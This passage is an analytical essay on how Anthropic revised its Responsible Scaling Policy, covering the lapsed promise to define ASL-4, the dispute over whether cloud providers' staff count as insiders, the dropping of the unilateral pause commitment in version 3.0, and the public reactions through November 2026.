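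Greenblatt did not think the immediate danger was great. He was somewhat sympathetic to the view that security matters little for the weapons threshold, and said that a temporary lapse for Opus 4 would not have been a very big deal. He also thought most other AI companies had worse safety policies. He thought OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to be dangerous enough for ASL-3, but had much weaker protections. He mainly worried that outsiders would know just as little about compliance when models were far more dangerous.

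### The promise to define ASL-4

A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn another promise, made in version 1.0, to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. The definition was to include both the abilities that would call for ASL-4 and "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model is getting close to those abilities.

Version 2.1 ended this commitment on March 31, 2025, 52 days before the release of Opus 4. In the changelog, Anthropic said keeping it would add "unnecessary complexity", because dangerous abilities do not naturally come in groups that match the levels. A model might be close to dangerous in biology but far from it in AI research. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

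That is a sensible way to organize the thresholds, but Anthropic could still have published its tests for each one in advance.

On the day Opus 4 came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely drew attention to the lapsed promise in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. He reported that Anthropic was treating the model as ASL-3 although its current policy did not publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed what the levels meant. But Anthropic's changelog lists the end of the commitment under March 2025. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, citing its formal amendment process.

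Lovely later updated the article to clarify that Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF linked from its updates page, although the page itself did not highlight it. The page's entry for version 2.1 describes the new commitment to reconsider the thresholds but does not mention the old commitment it replaced, so someone who read only that summary would have missed the change.

He added another reply from Anthropic, which said that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Version 2.2 does state which abilities would call for ASL-4 safeguards, which answers the broadest version of his complaint, and Anthropic concluded before the release that Opus 4 did not need them. But as Obsolete noted in the updated article, the policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign evaluations that version 1.0 had promised.

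The difference matters because the thresholds are general. One is the ability to "substantially uplift" a state weapons program, and experts could disagree for a long time about whether a model has it. If Anthropic had published its tests and the scores it would consider worrying before training the model, outsiders could have compared the results with them. Instead, the company chose the tests and interpreted the results when it already had a model to release. It may well have been right about Opus 4, but it had promised to make that judgment easier to check.

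### Are cloud providers' staff "insiders"?

The insider footnote caused another dispute in November 2025. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their customers from their own data centers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that this put Anthropic in breach of its policy.

Habryka's argument starts from the list of attackers that Anthropic promised to be highly protected against. The list includes corporate espionage teams, with no exemption for teams at the companies that host Anthropic's models. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered its team to steal Claude, the team could get physical access to the machines and might be able to alter the access logs. It is extremely hard to protect a computer from someone with unlimited physical access. Anthropic had published a paper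 on how to make this kind of theft much harder, but Habryka believed that most data centers did not yet take the measures it described.

He did not think such a theft was likely. He put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He did not find Anthropic's choice especially reckless either, but it bothered him that the company did not seem to be doing what it had promised in its policy.

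Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that ASL-3 protections applied everywhere Anthropic deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers, but he would not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky wrote that the May 14 change put the threat Habryka described outside the policy's scope. After a further exchange with Clinton, Habryka concluded that Anthropic counted cloud providers' staff as "insiders" and their executives as "sophisticated insiders". On that reading, the company could apply the full standard everywhere without having to protect against those executives.

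The wording of the policy favors Habryka. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", which would be an odd way to describe people who work for Google. The standard also has a separate clause requiring Anthropic to document how its models will meet the same criteria in outside environments. Karnofsky, however, argued for a broader meaning, citing guidance from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. He said that people with authorized access pose similar security problems whoever employs them. Anthropic also requires its partners to have their own protections against insider threats, so it recognizes that a cloud provider's staff can be insiders of some kind.

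Karnofsky then complicated his own defense by saying that he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorized to access the weights themselves. The footnote instead refers to access to systems that process the weights, and he was not sure why, even after asking around. On his narrower reading, the exclusion would not cover an executive who could reach the machines but had no permission to see the weights. Habryka replied that this put Anthropic back in breach. Karnofsky guessed that such a person would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, but he was not confident.

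This exchange supports Greenblatt's complaint that the footnote was unclear. Six months after Anthropic adopted it, an employee defending the policy in public could not explain a phrase that determines whom it excludes. Habryka estimated that the broad definition covered about 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights, but gave no figure.

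Habryka suggested that Anthropic openly exempt the major cloud providers, or at least define "insider" or use a different word. Karnofsky agreed to press for a clarification or revision in the next version of the policy. He added that the dispute had made him more doubtful that the policy should contain so much specific detail.

In the next version of the RSP, in February 2026, Anthropic removed the list of attackers and the insider footnote, and left "insider" undefined. It said that fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid for future models. Nobody outside the company has established whether it had breached the policy, and the text that could have been used to decide this is no longer in force.

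In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that could help amateurs make weapons, it recommends that developers guard against "opportunistic theft", a term that does not readily cover a planned theft by a cloud provider's executives. For models that reach the AI-research threshold, it recommends protection even against malicious insiders with the highest access, including a developer's chief executive. That is much stricter than the May 2025 standard, but it is only a recommendation.

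## How does Anthropic defend revising its own policy, and do the arguments hold?

Anthropic has defended its revisions on four grounds: it follows a set procedure, it learns things the first drafters could not have known, it cannot make AI safe by holding back alone, and it would rather change a rule openly than pretend to meet it. The fullest defense is Holden Karnofsky's LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky led the drafting of version 3.0, but the post gives his own views. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, and now thinks parts of that idea were a mistake.

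He also has a large financial interest in the company. He is married to Daniela Amodei, its president, and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) put each co-founder's stake at more than $20 billion after the stock market listing.

### A defined process

In May 2025, Lovely asked Anthropic what a commitment means if the company can reverse it without public scrutiny. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the RSP was not something that "can be updated at any time", and pointed to the amendment clause.

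The clause prevents some abuses. For example, an executive can't drop a rule on the morning of a launch, because the old text stays in force until the board votes and Anthropic publishes a new one. But the clause does little to slow changes. Anthropic completed three amendments in under eight weeks in the spring of 2026. Only executives and directors have to agree to an amendment, and the Trust only gives advice.

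Lovely accepted that a company should update its safety plan as it learns, but he wanted a clear distinction between clarifying a rule and reneging on one. The RSP does not make that distinction. Anthropic could make it by requiring a notice period, a larger board majority or the Trust's consent for any amendment that weakens a promise. People would disagree about whether some amendments do, but ending the promise to pause clearly did.

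Karnofsky makes little use of the procedural argument. He writes that Anthropic has always been able to revise the policy, which concedes much of what the spokesperson denied. He wants people to judge each change on its merits, without presuming that change is bad. That is reasonable for a plan but less suited to a promise, which is useful because other people can rely on it without arguing the matter again each time the company changes its mind.

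### Learning from experience

Anthropic says it always meant the RSP to be a "living document". In 2023 its models were essentially chat programs, and by 2026 they could use computers and carry out long tasks on their own.

Some of the lessons Anthropic reports are real. It had expected a model to cross a threshold at a recognizable moment, when the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models began passing most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available.

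Karnofsky also thinks targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The RSP's requirement for strong defenses against jailbreaks was both. Meeting it took cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have managed it without something like the RSP.

Security went less well, partly because employees disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard meant. Some thought it required stopping even sophisticated technical staff with authorized access to the model weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such staff. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably meets this less demanding interpretation even without its limits on outgoing data, which had been a main focus of the security work. His account suggests that, in the May 2025 footnote, Anthropic was choosing the easier interpretation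 more than clarifying a settled goal.

When Anthropic changes a rule shortly before having to follow it, the timing alone doesn't show whether the company was acting on what it had learned or avoiding the rule. People study a rule most closely when they are about to apply it, so both kinds of change would cluster near the deadline. Whether the company had learned anything new is a more useful test.

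Much of the reasoning behind version 3.0 predated it. Karnofsky says he had doubted from the start that a company could protect its weights from states if powerful AI arrived soon, but he supported the goal anyway, expecting that people would "figure something out". He also says the poor outlook for regulation was not a recent discovery. He had not expected people to treat the RSP as a set of hard commitments and make it so difficult to revise. Habryka, commenting on the post, recalled repeatedly warning people that security against state hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. He says almost every Anthropic employee he spoke to dismissed this.

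Anthropic was also getting closer to having to apply the old rule. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and in November 2026, less than nine months after the rewrite, the company announced that it had met the threshold for AI research. Karnofsky says he wanted the change sooner. He argues that a change at the "last possible moment" would have sent other companies a much worse signal than a principled revision. This is a fair defense of version 3.0, but it is awkward for version 2.2, which Anthropic adopted eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

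Karnofsky's best evidence that the old rule was doing harm concerns Anthropic's own judgment. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, at great cost. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. Version 3.0 relieves the pressure by removing the automatic requirement to stop or slow down. Anthropic could instead have kept the requirement and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. As GovAI notes, Anthropic argues that no well-established organizations exist to do broad external reviews, but it could have promised to work with them once they existed.

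### What a lone pause would achieve

The argument about competitors matters most because it is the only one that would justify going ahead with a model Anthropic itself considered dangerous. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that a single company cannot provide some protections on its own. It cites a report in which the research organization RAND found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

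Anthropic took a different view in 2023. In a footnote to version 1.0, it refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. It was then considering how dangerous its own model was, whereas it later argued from how much danger the model adds to a world that already contains the others.

How much this matters depends on the kind of risk. Suppose that five companies each offer a model that could help terrorists build a weapon, and that the chance of an attack is 5% if at least one of the models is available. (These numbers are invented.) If only Anthropic withdraws its model, the chance is still 5%. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing to the risk, but the risk remains until all five withdraw theirs. Under the footnote, Anthropic would withdraw its model anyway, at great disadvantage to itself and with no direct benefit, so the later view is more convincing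 for this kind of risk.

Loss of control, the danger that the AI-research threshold largely addresses, is different because each company's models are a separate source of risk. If each of the five has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 23%. If one of them stops, it falls to about 19%. That benefit disappears only if the pause raises the risk from each of the other four to more than about 6%. Anthropic may be right that losing its influence would have such an effect, but it has mostly asserted this rather than shown it.

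Anthropic made allowances for competitors' conduct well before version 3.0. The emergency exception in version 1.0 was narrow, but as GovAI points out, Anthropic broadened it in the second version to cover careless rivals in general. The promise to pause was therefore already conditional, which supports Anthropic's claim that version 3.0 removed less than many people thought. It also raises the question of why Anthropic did not keep the exception and use it if necessary.

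METR's 2023 outline for these policies, which Karnofsky quotes, had a similar exception, but a company that used it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was doing so and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks such an announcement would have little effect because the evidence of danger would still be ambiguous. He thinks other companies would learn that they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient and nobody would react. He concedes that keeping the exception would not obviously have been wrong.

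GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing in a personal capacity, also object that the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. But that temptation remains under version 3.0, which still lets the company appeal to marginal risk, though the board and the Trust must then approve the Risk Report.

Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted governments to solve the collective problem. A Risk Report that called the danger unacceptable but defended a release anyway would not have the same effect. Karnofsky replies that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, so he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both held back. If he is right, promises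 to delay when others are careful will rarely matter either, and only a law would help.

One commenter on the LessWrong post objected that political will depends partly on the leading developers, and that Amodei had used his influence to make a pause seem not worth considering. Williams and Freund make the milder argument that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for it than it had by early 2026.

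Anthropic has since pushed harder for regulation, with mixed results. In June 2026 Amodei called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which leaked that autumn, would have overridden significant parts of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing.

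### Changing the rule openly

Anthropic says it could have avoided the difficulty by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet. The promise to pause would have stayed in the policy but meant very little. The company says this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, so it chose to admit the problem and restructure the policy before reaching those levels.

Williams and Freund largely accept this. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was negative, mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They changed their minds after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They had never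 thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

They don't agree entirely, because they think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of ability. These suggestions are hard for Anthropic to dismiss, because Karnofsky's main worry about binding rules is that nobody can foresee which technical measures will make sense. A spending floor or a board vote requires little foresight.

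Their worry about imitation has some basis. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, and many had modeled them on the RSP. Those companies could copy Anthropic's retreat without copying its Risk Reports. Karnofsky thinks little would be lost, because he doesn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly over such a policy. He hopes that outsiders will compare the companies' reports and shame the weaker ones into improving. As he admits, nothing in the text forces a company to write a good report, and the pressure to do so depends on how much the public cares about AI risk.

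Anthropic deserves some credit for being open about version 3.0. It published a long explanation of what had failed, and Karnofsky took personal responsibility for the change. Anthropic was less open in March 2025, when the summary on its updates page left out the promise it was withdrawing. Being open about dropping a promise also does not help people who had already acted on it.

### Did people rely on the promise?

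Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to see the RSP as Anthropic "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning a commitment it could not later undo, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way, and that he should hold the company to account. Another commenter said the change broke a meaningful promise that people had used in making career decisions.

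Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in this, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had relied on it. Habryka's examples were mostly private conversations, which outsiders can't check, but one was public. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had rebuked a critic who said the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger now replied that he had meant that the policy's text was clear, not that it would never change. Habryka answered that what really mattered was whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea, since otherwise they would just change the policy.

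Habryka has the stronger argument, because someone who asks when a company will pause wants to know what it will do, and the policy's text was a poor guide to that. Hubinger explained the rewrite by saying that the original approach depended on turning such policies into regulation, which had become extremely unlikely, whereas Karnofsky said the main reason was to fix design flaws.

Relying on the RSP may have harmed more than individual careers. Habryka argued that the AI safety community had put most of its effort into conditional commitments and the tests they required, when it could have campaigned for direct limits on AI development. He guessed that about 60% of its talent and funding had moved into such plans. Another commenter thought he was overstating it, and Karnofsky replied that he had seen even less political appetite for slowing AI down immediately.

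Not everyone had believed the promise. A comment on another LessWrong post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime pessimist about AI, as saying that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had any faith in the RSP. A commenter reasonably asked where he had called it empty in advance.

### The statement of November 2026

The dispute reached a much wider public on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), organized by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The statement does not name the RSP, but the Center's announcement does. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the announcement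 cites the February 2026 change, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

*AISN #86*, an issue of the Center's newsletter, reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Verdon presumably does not want the promise to pause restored, so the number of signatures is little evidence of what signers think about the RSP in particular. "Quietly" is also an unfair description of version 3.0, which Anthropic announced and defended at length. It fits the changes of spring 2025 better.

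Anthropic does not seem to have answered the statement point by point. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that the company had sought a "race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. Amodei had addressed the charge about the RSP a month earlier, when Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included version 3.0 in a list of complaints. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict filters against biological weapons and the delayed release of its Mythos model. These measures are good evidence that the company will make sacrifices, but they do not address Calvin's complaint that it had given up a commitment to make them.

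On the day of the listing, Amodei went further than the RSP. He said Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe and under human control, and would not give in to business or political pressure. NPR does not report him making an exception for careless competitors. Taken literally, his statement is close to the unilateral commitment Anthropic had removed from the policy nine months earlier.

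Amodei's essay at the end of the month relies more on law. He proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a managed pace for frontier AI as a whole. He hopes to "formalize over time" the voluntary steps Anthropic has already taken, and says the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

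A law of this kind would largely answer the argument about competitors, because American rivals would face the same limits, though Chinese developers would not. It would also prevent Anthropic's board from loosening those limits by itself. Until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic can withdraw any of these voluntary steps on its own authority, and it does not need a board vote to drop a pledge recorded only in a speech or an essay.
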